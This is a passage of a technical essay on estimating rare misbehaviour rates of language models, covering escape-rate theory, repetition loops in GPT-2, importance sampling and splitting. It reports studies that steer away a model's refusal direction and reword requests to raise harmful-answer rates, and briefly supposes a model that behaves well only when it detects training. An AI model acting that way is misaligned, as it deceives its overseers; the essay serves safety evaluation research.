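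With a constant hazard, many short runs can replace one long one. *Accelerated dynamics* (2015) describes running N settled copies side by side, stopping when the first one leaves, and multiplying the elapsed time by N. The result has the same distribution as the exit time of a single copy. With 1,000 copies at T = 0.1, the first exit comes after about 24.5 time units instead of 24,500. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total amount of simulation. Runs with no exits can be pooled in the same way. If 1,000 copies each spend ten time units in the well and none leaves, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the escape rate per time unit.

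But the copies have to settle first. *A Generalized Parallel Replica Dynamics* (2014) puts the time this takes at roughly 1/(λ₂ − λ₁), where λ₁ is the escape rate and λ₂ is the next slowest rate in the system. For example, an agent might spend its first 50 steps reading instructions and only later get access to a password. A thousand runs of 50 steps would then provide no evidence about what it does with the password, even though they contain as many steps as one run of 50,000.

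### Where the formula stops working

Kramers' formula requires weak noise, meaning that T is far below ΔE. As T approaches ΔE, the ball crosses the ridge so easily that the well barely confines it. The system must also settle within the well much faster than it leaves.

With more than two wells, the average wait can be much longer than a typical one. In an example from Berglund, a ball in a shallow well almost always goes straight to its destination, but occasionally falls into a deep well on the way. Suppose the direct trip averages about 1,000 steps and one ball in a thousand gets stuck for a billion steps. The overall average is then about a million steps, although half the balls arrive within roughly 700. A tester who watched a few hundred balls would probably estimate the average at about 1,000.

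The landscape and the noise must also stay fixed. If T doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 for 1% of the time, that 1% accounts for about 60% of all crossings, so a rate calculated from the average temperature would be less than half the true one. An agent that mostly does routine work but sometimes receives a confusing error message may have similarly uneven risk.

Finally, the ball's next movement must depend only on its present position. This Markov assumption fails whenever the analyst's definition of the state leaves out relevant history.

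The random pushes in Kramers' theory also have no maximum size, so the ball always escapes eventually. Deser, Römer and colleagues (2025), in *Chaotic Kramers' Law*, study the possible collapse of an Atlantic ocean current and replace the usual noise with fast chaotic forcing of limited size. They point out that the probability of escape may then be exactly zero for some settings. Some ways of sampling text limit the noise similarly.

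### The cheapest way out

Many systems have no energy function. Berglund's formulation requires that, in the long run, each movement happens as often as its reverse. Text generation violates this because the model adds tokens and never removes them. Freidlin and Wentzell's theory of large deviations covers such systems by assigning each path a measure of how unlikely it is, instead of assigning each state an energy.

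Let f(x) be the direction and speed in which the system would move at x without noise. A path φ then has the cost

I(φ) = ½ ∫ |φ̇ − f(φ)|² dt

where φ̇ is the velocity along the path. Going with the flow is free, and any departure from it costs the square of the difference for as long as it lasts. For weak noise, the probability that the system follows a path closely is roughly exp(−I/2T). The lowest cost of any path from the safe state to the edge of the safe region, however long the path takes, plays the part of the barrier. If that cost is V, the average exit time grows like exp(V/2T).

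For the ball, this reproduces the earlier result. Without noise, the ball slides downhill at speed |E′|. The most likely way up is to retrace that slide at the same speed, which has an action of exactly 2ΔE. Dividing by 2T gives ΔE/T, the exponent in Kramers' formula. Climbing at twice or half that speed raises the action to 2.25ΔE, which makes the climb about 12 times less likely at T = 0.05.

As the noise weakens, nearly all exits therefore take the same route. If this held for a language model, finding the most probable route to a failure would give a tester most of the failure rate. But at ordinary noise levels, many less probable routes can together contribute more than the most probable one. Suppose that one harmful answer has a probability of 10^-12 and a million others have 10^-13 each. The total is about 10^-7, so an estimate based on the most probable answer would be 100,000 times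 too low. The theory also gives only the exponential part of the rate, so in the weak-noise limit it treats a rate of exp(−V/2T) and one a thousand times higher as the same.

### How close is a run to failing?

The committor is the probability, from a given state, of reaching failure before returning to the safe mode or ending the run. It is a better measure of progress towards failure than distance from the safe state or height on the barrier. Berglund introduces the committor with a random walk that steps left or right with equal probability. If the safe state is at 0 and failure is at 10, the committor at each position between them is the average of its values at the two neighbours, so it rises in a straight line from 0 at the safe state to 0.5 at position 5 and 1 at failure.

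The committor rises much more abruptly on a landscape with a barrier. In Kim's landscape, let x = −1 be safe and x = 1 be failure. At x = −0.5, halfway to the ridge, the ball has gained 56% of the height it needs. But at T = 0.1 its committor there is only about 0.2%, so about 499 out of 500 such balls will slide back to x = −1 before reaching x = 1. The committor is about 6% at x = −0.25 and 50% at the ridge.

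For a language model, the committor of a partial answer is the probability that the finished answer will be a failure if the rest is sampled as usual. It equals the average of the committors after each possible next token, weighted by those tokens' probabilities. If one possible next token has a probability of 0.001 and leads to harmful text half the time, and no other token ever does, the committor before the next token is sampled is 0.0005.

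The committor would be the best measure of progress for deciding which partial runs to copy in splitting. But its value at the start of a run is the failure rate itself, so anyone who knew it everywhere would not need to estimate the rate. In practice, people use an approximation, such as a progress score computed from the model's internal signals or from the text so far.

### From temperature to tokens

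Before sampling a token, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software divides the logits by the sampling temperature T, exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting probabilities form a Boltzmann distribution with the negative logit as the energy. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls this correspondence an identity, which is correct for a single token.

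If the logits of two tokens differ by 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000, the less likely token is exp(−9.21/T) times as probable as the other at temperature T. Its probability is 10^-4 at temperature 1 and 10^-8 at temperature 0.5. If this token were the only way to fail, halving the temperature would reduce the failure rate by a factor of 10,000.

The same law does not hold for whole answers, because the software rescales the probabilities separately at each token. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. If complete answers followed the Boltzmann distribution, halving the temperature would square their probabilities and rescale them once, which would raise the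 B answer to 82%. Instead, the software squares and rescales the probabilities of the first token, which raises A to 69% and lowers the B answer to 31%. If the B answer is the failure, applying the Boltzmann distribution to complete answers would predict about twice as many failures at the lower temperature, when there would actually be fewer.

A version of the law does hold at very low temperatures. If always taking the most probable token gives a safe answer to an input, the failure probability for that input shrinks like exp(−G/T) as the temperature T approaches zero. Here G is the smallest total logit gap of any failing answer, where the total is the sum, over the answer's tokens, of how far each token's logit lies below that of the most probable token at that point. G plays the role of the barrier height. At the temperatures people normally use, though, several tokens often have logits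 within T of the highest, so the noise is not weak.

### How GPT-2 gets stuck in a loop and leaves it

Farid distinguishes three kinds of dynamics in a language model. Dynamics over depth carry the representation of the text through the model's layers, and are deterministic once the weights and input are fixed. Dynamics over training change the weights at each step, with noise from the random choice of training examples. Dynamics over generation extend the text with sampled tokens. The failure rate of answers is a property of generation, so a barrier that keeps the weights in place during training is no evidence about how often the finished model fails.

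Farid then measured barriers during generation, using a well-known fault of small models. Once they have repeated a phrase a few times, they may keep repeating it until they run out of space. Here the well is the failure, so escaping it is a recovery, whereas leaving a safe mode is a failure. Farid gave 40 short sentence openings to GPT-2 Small and to Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, and always chose the most probable next token. In both models, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop.

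While a loop continues, its text is fixed in advance, and so are the logits. Farid could therefore calculate the exact probability of leaving the loop at any temperature from a single recorded run. He defined the barrier as the smallest gap in one cycle between the logit of the repeated token and that of its best competitor. At low temperatures, the escape probability per cycle should be close to exp(−barrier/T). He estimated the barrier from how the escape probability changed with temperature, and the estimate typically differed from the measured gap by 6.9% for GPT-2 and 5.7% for Pythia-160M. These figures exclude loops whose escape probability never fell below 1% at the temperatures he tried. The exponential follows from how the software turns logits into probabilities, so the agreement is a limited test, but it does confirm that the smallest gap governs how soon the model leaves the loop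 at low temperatures.

The barrier also grows while the model is in the loop. In GPT-2 its median was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature 0.5, this lowers exp(−barrier/T) from 0.49 to 0.0007. The hazard of leaving therefore falls as the loop continues, and a test covering only the first few cycles would greatly overestimate how easily the model recovers. In most loops the barrier eventually levelled off, at a median of 4.2. With plain temperature sampling the model would always leave such a loop eventually, but this could take far longer than the maximum text length allows.

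Many applications don't use plain sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a total probability such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that once the repeated token's probability reaches that threshold, it is the only one left, and the model cannot leave the loop at that step. They gave eleven open models sentences and other short texts repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, the model could not leave the loop at any point in the last ten repetitions for between 71% and 100% of these texts, depending on the model, whereas with plain sampling it could leave at every step. Top-p sampling is a case of noise of limited size in a language model, and it can also remove failures. If a harmful answer requires a token that top-p discards, its probability drops from perhaps one in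 a million to exactly zero. A failure rate measured with plain sampling may therefore not apply to a product that uses top-p, and vice versa.

Looping failures also become more common at lower temperatures. When Farid let GPT-2 generate 200 tokens freely, 68% of its texts ended in a loop at temperature 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. Raising the temperature only when a loop started cut the share at 0.3 to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive by a broader measure. The model's output no longer met the definition of a loop, but the model had not recovered because the repeated text remained in its context.

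### Can a barrier height predict a misbehaviour rate?

The theory does explain why failure rates can vary so much. Token probabilities multiply, so modest changes in a few logits can change a failure rate enormously. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, one rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers by a factor of about 190,000. Making just four tokens 21 times as probable would have the same effect, though nobody has shown that this is what happened to Phi-4.

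Predicting a failure rate requires a barrier estimated from something other than that rate, and the prediction has to match failures that weren't used in the estimate. Calculating −T ln(rate) from an observed failure rate and calling the result a barrier only restates the rate on a different scale.

Farid's loops come closest. From one recorded run per loop, he took the barrier's initial height, its final height and how fast it grew. He added one constant per model, chosen by trying several values, and predicted the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving a given number of cycles. For 4 to 256 cycles, the typical error was between 9% and 25%. Because the escape rate depends exponentially on the barrier height divided by the temperature, these errors are much larger when expressed as rates. With a barrier of 4.2, using a temperature of 0.625 instead of 0.5, which is 25%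 too high, makes escape more than five times as likely.

Farid also had a great advantage over someone testing for misbehaviour, because the model was already in the loop and the text ahead was certain. A tester who wants to know how often a model leaves a safe mode faces an enormous number of possible routes, most of which nobody has seen. Even for loops, he lists as an open problem how to predict from the prompt and the weights when one will start. A newer model, Qwen3-0.6B, got stuck without repeating itself exactly. In 13 of 18 attempts at temperature 0.2, it kept rephrasing the same step of a maths problem until it ran out of space, so there was no fixed cycle in which to measure a gap.

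Research on training gives another reason for caution. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies Kramers' theory to networks that suddenly improve long after they seem to have stopped learning. The calculated barrier along the easiest path was about 0.003, but the barrier inferred from the actual escape times was 0.15, 50 times as high. The paper attributes the gap to the network's many dimensions, which may well be right, but a prediction based only on the calculated barrier would have greatly underestimated the wait.

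No one appears to have measured a barrier in a language model and used it to predict how often the model misbehaves. A convincing attempt would calculate barriers from logits in safe runs, use them to predict failure rates on new prompts, and check the predictions by direct sampling on prompts that fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Without such a result, a tester who needs the failure rate at a particular temperature and top-p setting has to sample at that setting, or sample at another setting and correct exactly for the difference.

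## How does importance sampling estimate a rare failure rate, and when does it mislead?

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model chooses between one safe and one harmful token, and the harmful one has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1. Ten thousand draws will contain one failure on average. At temperature 2, the harmful token's probability rises to about 1%, so 10,000 draws will contain about 99 failures. The tester can calculate both probabilities, divide the original by the raised one, and count each failure as 0.0101 of a failure. The estimate still averages 1 in 10,000, but its relative error falls from about 100% to 10%.

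The altered distribution, here the model at temperature 2, is called the proposal. A run's importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

### Why the correction is unbiased

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model produces the run y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. F(y) is 1 if the run is a failure and 0 if it is not. The tester draws N runs from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N:

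estimate = (1/N) × Σ F(yᵢ) P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

To find the expected value of one term, multiply its value for each possible run by the probability that the proposal produces that run, and add up the results:

Σ Q(y) × F(y) P(y)/Q(y) = Σ F(y) P(y) = p

Q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true failure rate p. The only condition is that the proposal can produce every failing run that the original model can. Top-p sampling can break this condition. If the tester applies top-p to the proposal but the product uses plain sampling, the proposal never produces failing runs that contain a discarded token, so the estimate leaves them out.

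Because token probabilities multiply, a text's weight is the product of the ratios at each token. The tester gets these ratios by passing the finished text through both models. An agent's run also depends on what tools return and what users reply. If tools and users respond to the same actions in the same way under P and Q, the probabilities of their responses cancel. Angell and colleagues propose weights of this kind for conversations with a simulated user, though they tested only single answers.

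### Scarce failures and uneven weights

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. Yang and colleagues split its variance into two parts, which, after division by p², are

relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the proposal's failure rate. The first part is large when the proposal rarely fails. The second part depends on the chi-square divergence, χ², which measures how differently the two models distribute probability among failing runs. If P\*(y) is the share of the original model's failures that take the form y, and Q\*(y) is the corresponding share for the proposal, then χ² = Σ P\*(y)²/Q\*(y) − 1. χ² is zero when the two shares are equal for every y.

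The formula follows from the weights. A failing run has weight (p/r) × P\*(y)/Q\*(y). The square of this weight averages (p/r)² × (1 + χ²) over the proposal's failures. Since a fraction r of all runs fail, the average squared term is p²(1 + χ²)/r. Subtracting p² gives the variance of one term, and dividing that by p² gives the expression in the square brackets.

| Source of the runs | Its failure rate r | χ² | Relative variance | Runs for a 10% error |
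|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, p = 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 0 | 1,000,000/N | 100 million |
| Proposal | 1% | 0 | 99/N | 9,900 |
| Proposal | 50% | 0 | 1/N | 100 |
| Proposal | 50% | 10 | 21/N | 2,100 |
| Proposal | 50% | 100 | 201/N | 20,100 |

Even with a divergence of 10, the proposal that fails half the time needs almost 50,000 times fewer runs than direct sampling. But with a divergence of 100, it needs twice as many runs as a proposal that fails only 1% of the time and has perfectly even weights. Making a model fail more often can therefore make the estimate worse.

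The ideal proposal produces only failing runs, each with 1/p times its original probability. Every weight is then p, so a single run gives the exact failure rate. Building this proposal would require multiplying each token's original probability by the committor after that token and rescaling, so it is as infeasible as computing the committor.

### Small gaps multiply over a long answer

Because the weight is a product over tokens, small differences between the models accumulate. If the proposal gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 3% lower than the original model does, the answer's weight is (1/0.97)^200, or about 440. With the same gap, the weight would be about 4.6 for 50 tokens and about 17 trillion for 1,000. Random differences mostly cancel. If each token's probability were 3% too high or too low at random, the weight of a typical 200-token answer would be off by a factor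 of about 1.5. The large weights come from answers whose style or wording the proposal consistently makes less likely.

Angell and colleagues limit the gaps in two ways. First, they have the proposal generate only the beginning of the answer and the original model generate the rest. Every ratio after the switch is then 1, which suits failures that depend on the opening words. Second, they blend the two models' probabilities at each token, so every answer the original model could give remains possible. This satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate but barely limits the variance. With an equal blend, the ratio at a single token cannot exceed 2, but over 200 tokens the weight could in principle reach 2^200, or about 10^60.

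Mixing whole runs gives a much stronger guarantee. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the original model or the proposal writes the entire answer, and the tester weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by the average of its probabilities under the two. No weight can then exceed 2, so even with a bad proposal the variance is at most about twice that of direct sampling. The drawback is that about half the runs come from the original model.

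### How a missed path makes the rate look low

Suppose a model has a failure rate of one in a million and fails in two ways, A and B, equally often. The proposal fails half the time, almost always through A and only once in 100,000 runs through B. A failure through A has a weight of about one in a million, and a failure through B has a weight of 0.05.

A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no failures through B. It will contain about 500 failures through A, and the estimate will then be about 0.5 in a million, half the true rate. The tester would see many failures with nearly equal weights and calculate a relative error of about 3%. The method's true relative error is about 500%, because χ² is about 12,500.

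B appears in the remaining 1% of tests. One such failure adds 0.05/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average over all tests because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates, but a tester who runs the test once will probably get the low figure. If B accounted for 99% of the original model's failures instead of half, the usual estimate would be a hundredth of the true rate and look just as stable.

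Testers often check importance sampling by calculating the effective sample size, which compares the squared sum of the observed weights with the sum of their squares. A low value indicates uneven weights in the sample, but the calculation omits the weights of paths that never appeared. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the effective sample size can remain high while the true divergence is arbitrarily large.

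This can happen in many ways with language models. For example, when the original model fails, it may usually begin with a refusal and then turn harmful, but a proposal that makes the model stop refusing might rarely write such an answer. If proposals built in different ways give different estimates, that can reveal the gap, but they may all miss the same kind of failure.

A grader's mistake can instead make the estimate far too high. Suppose the proposal fails half the time and the model being tested fails once in a million answers. A harmless answer then has an average weight of about 2, while a failure has an average weight of 2 in a million. Wrongly flagging one harmless answer among 1,000 adds about 0.002 to the estimate, making it about 2,000 times too high. A person can catch this kind of error by reading only the few flagged answers with the largest weights.

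### Scoring estimates across orders of magnitude

Researchers can test a method on events whose rates they know, but squared relative error is a poor way to score the estimates. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. A method that almost always underestimates can therefore look good if its rare large overestimates don't occur in the test. Yang and colleagues observed this with an event whose rate was about 10^-10. The estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, worse than for any other event they compared, yet this event showed the largest improvement over direct sampling in squared relative error.

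Wu and Hilton use a score based on the Itakura–Saito divergence, a measure from speech processing. If x is the true rate divided by the estimate, the loss is

x − ln x − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true rate, so a tenfold error at 10^-9 counts as much as one at 10^-5. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that someone unsure of the rate minimizes their expected loss by reporting the average of the rates they believe are possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

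Yang and colleagues measure an estimator's accuracy by its quantile log error. They repeat the estimate many times, take the absolute value of log₁₀(estimate/true rate) each time, and report the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means that at least 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate.

| Estimate divided by true rate | Squared relative error | Itakura–Saito loss | Absolute log error |
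|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 94.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 81 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 9,801 | 3.6 | 2 |

Quantile log error excludes the worst 5% of estimates by design. In the example with paths A and B, it would be about 0.3, or a factor of two, even though one test in a hundred gives a rate 50 times too high. That may be acceptable to someone who only needs the order of magnitude.

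### Searching for unusual inputs

Wu and Hilton ran an early test of these methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers, always at temperature 0. They estimated how often a random input would make the model output a particular next token, drawing inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish word fragments. To get reference rates, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. They then picked up to 256 tokens per distribution with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and allowed each method about 2^16 (65,536) model calls per estimate. With that budget, direct sampling would almost always find no inputs that produce the chosen token.

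Two of their methods use importance sampling over inputs. The simpler one treats each position of the input separately, using gradients to estimate how much each possible token raises the logit of the target token and making the tokens that raise it more probable. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. It can find combinations of tokens that have an effect only together.

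Two other methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without searching for an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a bell curve to these shortfalls, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the shortfall is zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It combines each input's first part with every input's second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target.

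On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average Itakura–Saito loss of 1.48, compared with 1.92 for the position-by-position method, 2.16 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 2.48 for Gaussian Logit Difference. The best constant estimate, which stands in for direct sampling here, had a loss of 2.62. If all estimates were wrong by the same factor, a loss of 1.48 would mean that they were 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. On the one-layer model, the position-by-position method did best, with a loss of 1.37 against 1.55 for the random walk. Wu and Hilton think that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which the position-by-position method ignores.

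These losses make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Before scoring an estimate, Wu and Hilton adjusted it with a formula fitted to the known rates of the other tokens, separately for each method and distribution. They did this partly because many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined. A tester who faces a new failure has no known rates to fit such a formula to.

### Making a model less safe in order to measure it

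When the input is fixed and the outputs vary, the proposal has to be another language model, and the obvious choice is a less safe version of the original. Angell and colleagues make one by activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it generates text but doesn't change its weights. They use the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests as the direction associated with refusal. Removing part of that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often. They then search for a good combination of steering strength, blending and switching point on 10% of the requests, and use it for all of them.

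They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five small models described earlier. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 steered answers with one from 10,000 direct samples, and most of the estimates agreed. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate elicitation probabilities around 10^-4.

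Near 10^-4, however, the reference is very rough, because 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average. Even at 10^-3, where they contain about ten, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, including those with the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues put the probability that Phi-4 would answer one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, at 5 in a trillion. The experiment could not confirm that figure, and the true value could be far higher if the steered model missed the main way Phi-4 fails on this request.

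The method seems to find the more dangerous wordings. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 direct samples for each original wording and for the rewording they had rated worst. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary questions that might tempt a model to flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

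Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk of queries they had not evaluated. If a share S of queries have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − S^n. They estimated S from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, and the formula gave good predictions for the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups, and because they judged the forecast against their own estimates. The formula also can't predict a query worse than any in the evaluation, which requires extreme-value methods.

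Steering is also limited at very low rates because Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to find the steering direction, and failures to choose the settings. Yang and colleagues avoid this with Iterative Unalignment, which changes the model's weights to increase a score that rises as the failure becomes more likely, even before any failure has occurred. In each of 300 training steps, the altered model writes 128 texts, which are used to adjust its weights. A penalty discourages it from departing too far from the original model at any token. After training, they freeze the altered model and draw new texts from it for the estimate.

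When they kept the penalty too weak, the proposal concentrated on a few easy ways to produce the event, and the estimates were far too low, as in the example with paths A and B. When they kept it too strong, the proposal rarely produced the event. They therefore adjust the penalty during training according to how uneven the observed weights are.

They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a certain token within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. For these, they could calculate accurate reference rates without waiting for the token to appear. At each position in an ordinary text, they recorded the probability that the model would choose the token next, and they added up these probabilities, stopping if the token appeared. About a million texts gave the rate of an event near 10^-9 to within roughly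 1%. Counting how often the token appeared would have required about 100 billion texts to get within 10%.

The table shows how many texts Yang and colleagues needed on GPT-2 Small for at least 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference rate. The last column accounts for training the proposal, and a value below 1 means that direct sampling was more efficient. The single-token figures are averages over ten events.

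| Event | Failure rate | Texts, direct sampling | Texts, Iterative Unalignment | Gain in total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 10 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One token within 50 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order within 10 | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order within 10 | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
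| Three tokens in order within 10 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4 times |

For single tokens in this range, the speedup stayed above 800-fold even when estimates had to be within a factor of about three. With only 128 texts after training, the quantile log error for events between 10^-9 and 10^-7 averaged 1.17, or a factor of 15. That is imprecise by most standards, but precise enough to distinguish a rate of 10^-9 from one of 10^-6.

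The gains were smaller when an event could happen in more ways. For example, three tokens in any order can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to cover all of them. Errors were also larger on Gemma-2, which Yang and colleagues think may be due to its vocabulary, about five times the size of GPT-2's. The score was unusually informative because, for a single token, it was that token's average log-probability. A tester looking for real misbehaviour would need a substitute. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command when the failure is an agent deleting data without permission. A score that is too broad mostly wastes samples on harmless texts, but one that leaves out some kinds of failure creates a missed path, which the penalty cannot correct.

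### Sampling by rewriting whole answers

Dorman and colleagues reach rare outputs without building a second model. They define a tilted distribution over complete texts,

P_λ(y) = P(y) × exp(−λφ(y))/Z(λ)

where φ(y) is a score for the text, λ sets the strength and direction of the bias, and Z(λ) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ measures how hard a text is to read, a negative λ favours difficult texts.

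Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches a distribution through many small random changes. They start with a finished text, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that makes the texts follow the tilted distribution after many steps. They do this for several values of λ, then use a method from computational chemistry to combine the results and estimate all the Z(λ) together. P(y) cancels out of the weights, leaving only the scores and the Z(λ). If the original model writes the new endings, a tester mainly needs to be able to make it continue a chosen text.

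They demonstrated the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and studied how often its text is hard to read and how often its text has an extremely high or low probability. They used direct sampling for the reference values, which meant they could not check the rarest scores.

Yang and colleagues tried the method on five of their single-token events, with somewhat more computing time than their own method. It estimated 6.0 × 10^-4 for a token with a rate of 6.2 × 10^-4, and 7.4 × 10^-6 for one with a rate of 1.1 × 10^-5. It never produced the other three tokens, with rates from 1.8 × 10^-6 down to 1.4 × 10^-8, so it estimated zero for each. The estimates from their own method, Iterative Unalignment, were within 36% of the reference rate for all five. Yang and colleagues also note that such chains can pass the usual convergence checks without ever reaching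 the event.

The developers of the competing method ran this comparison and did not tune the bias for each event. In their test, the bias made the two more common tokens only 1.7 and 5.8 times as frequent, so a stronger bias might have found more. Still, new texts keep the beginning of old ones, so the chain explores mostly similar texts and can take very long to find an isolated way to fail.

### Who can use these methods, and on what

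Importance sampling with an altered model requires the probability of every token under both that model and the original. Steering also requires access to the activations, and Iterative Unalignment requires access to the weights. Developers have this access for their own models, but an outside tester who can only send requests to a commercial service usually does not. Angell and colleagues suggest future work on proposal distributions that need only token probabilities and control over the start of the answer.

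No study here shows that the method works on a large current model or on a long run. Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single answers from small models that do not reason at length before answering. An agent may write thousands of tokens. If the proposal gives each token a probability 0.1% lower than the model being tested does, the weight after 5,000 tokens is about 150.

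There is also little evidence on real misbehaviour. Angell and colleagues studied harmful answers, but could check their estimates only down to rates of about 10^-4. Yang and colleagues checked theirs down to 10^-9, but on events such as the appearance of a harmless word. The closest they came to misbehaviour was profanity, as judged by a simple classifier. For the rarest profanity event in ten tokens of GPT-2 Small output, with a rate of about 9 × 10^-5, they needed 64 texts after training instead of about 35,000. A convincing test would combine real failures, very low rates and reliable reference values, but Yang and colleagues note that these values are hard to obtain for realistic failures.

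### Estimating a failure nobody can find

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if the proposal produces at least one failure. Wu and Hilton want methods without this requirement. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But we can easily estimate the probability of that hash as 2^-256 by treating the output as 256 random bits.

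They worry about a model that tries to detect whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. They suggest drawing inputs from a distribution broad enough to give anything the model might meet in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. If the sign that triggers the action is as hard to find as an input that produces a given hash, a search will miss it, but a method based on the model's activations might not.

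Developers could also use such a method in training. If the estimate varies smoothly with the model's weights, they can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the established practice of finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. Activation-based estimates might reduce even failures that no one has found.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition is an early method that needs about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p, where p is the failure probability, if a failure depends equally on two independent parts of the activations. At p = 10^-9, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over direct sampling. In the experiments, using far more than 65,536 samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and they remained worse than those from importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude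 that the two parts, though uncorrelated, were not independent enough.

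## How do splitting methods reach failures that direct sampling misses?

Unlike importance sampling, splitting leaves the model as it is and changes which unfinished runs get the most computing time. When a run comes closer to failure, the tester copies it and continues each copy separately, so the next unlikely step gets many attempts instead of one. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 as a way to estimate how many particles pass through a thick shield. A simulated particle that got partway through the shield became several particles, each counting as a fraction of one.

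### Six small steps instead of one large one

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and the tester has a score that rises as a run approaches failure. The tester chooses six levels of the score, the last being the failure itself, so that a run at one level has a 10% chance of reaching the next.

The tester starts 1,000 runs. About 100 reach the first level, and the software saves each one when it arrives. It then draws 1,000 starting points at random from the saved runs, which gives each about ten copies, and continues the copies with fresh randomness. About 100 of them reach the second level, and the software saves and copies those the same way. After the sixth stage, about 100 runs have ended in failure, whereas 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly have produced none.

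A run has to pass every level to fail, so the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | level 5)

If each of the six stages has 1,000 runs, and 104, 97, 88, 110, 101 and 95 of them pass, the estimated failure probability is 0.104 × 0.097 × 0.088 × 0.110 × 0.101 × 0.095, or 0.94 in a million.

Each of these fractions has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. If the stages are independent, the six variances add up to 0.054, and the relative error is the square root of that, about 23%. Splitting achieves this with 6,000 partial runs, while direct sampling would need about 18 million full ones. For a failure rate of one in a billion, three more levels would bring the total to 9,000 partial runs and the error to 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion full runs to reach the same error.

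The stages are not independent, because copies of the same run share everything that happened before the copying. If most of the runs at level 4 descend from two or three of the original 1,000, they may all have the same unusual beginning. If only 100 of the 1,000 runs in each later stage are effectively independent, the relative error rises from 23% to about 68%. A tester can measure the actual error by repeating the whole procedure several times from scratch and comparing the estimates, which takes more runs but requires no theory.

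### What to copy, and when

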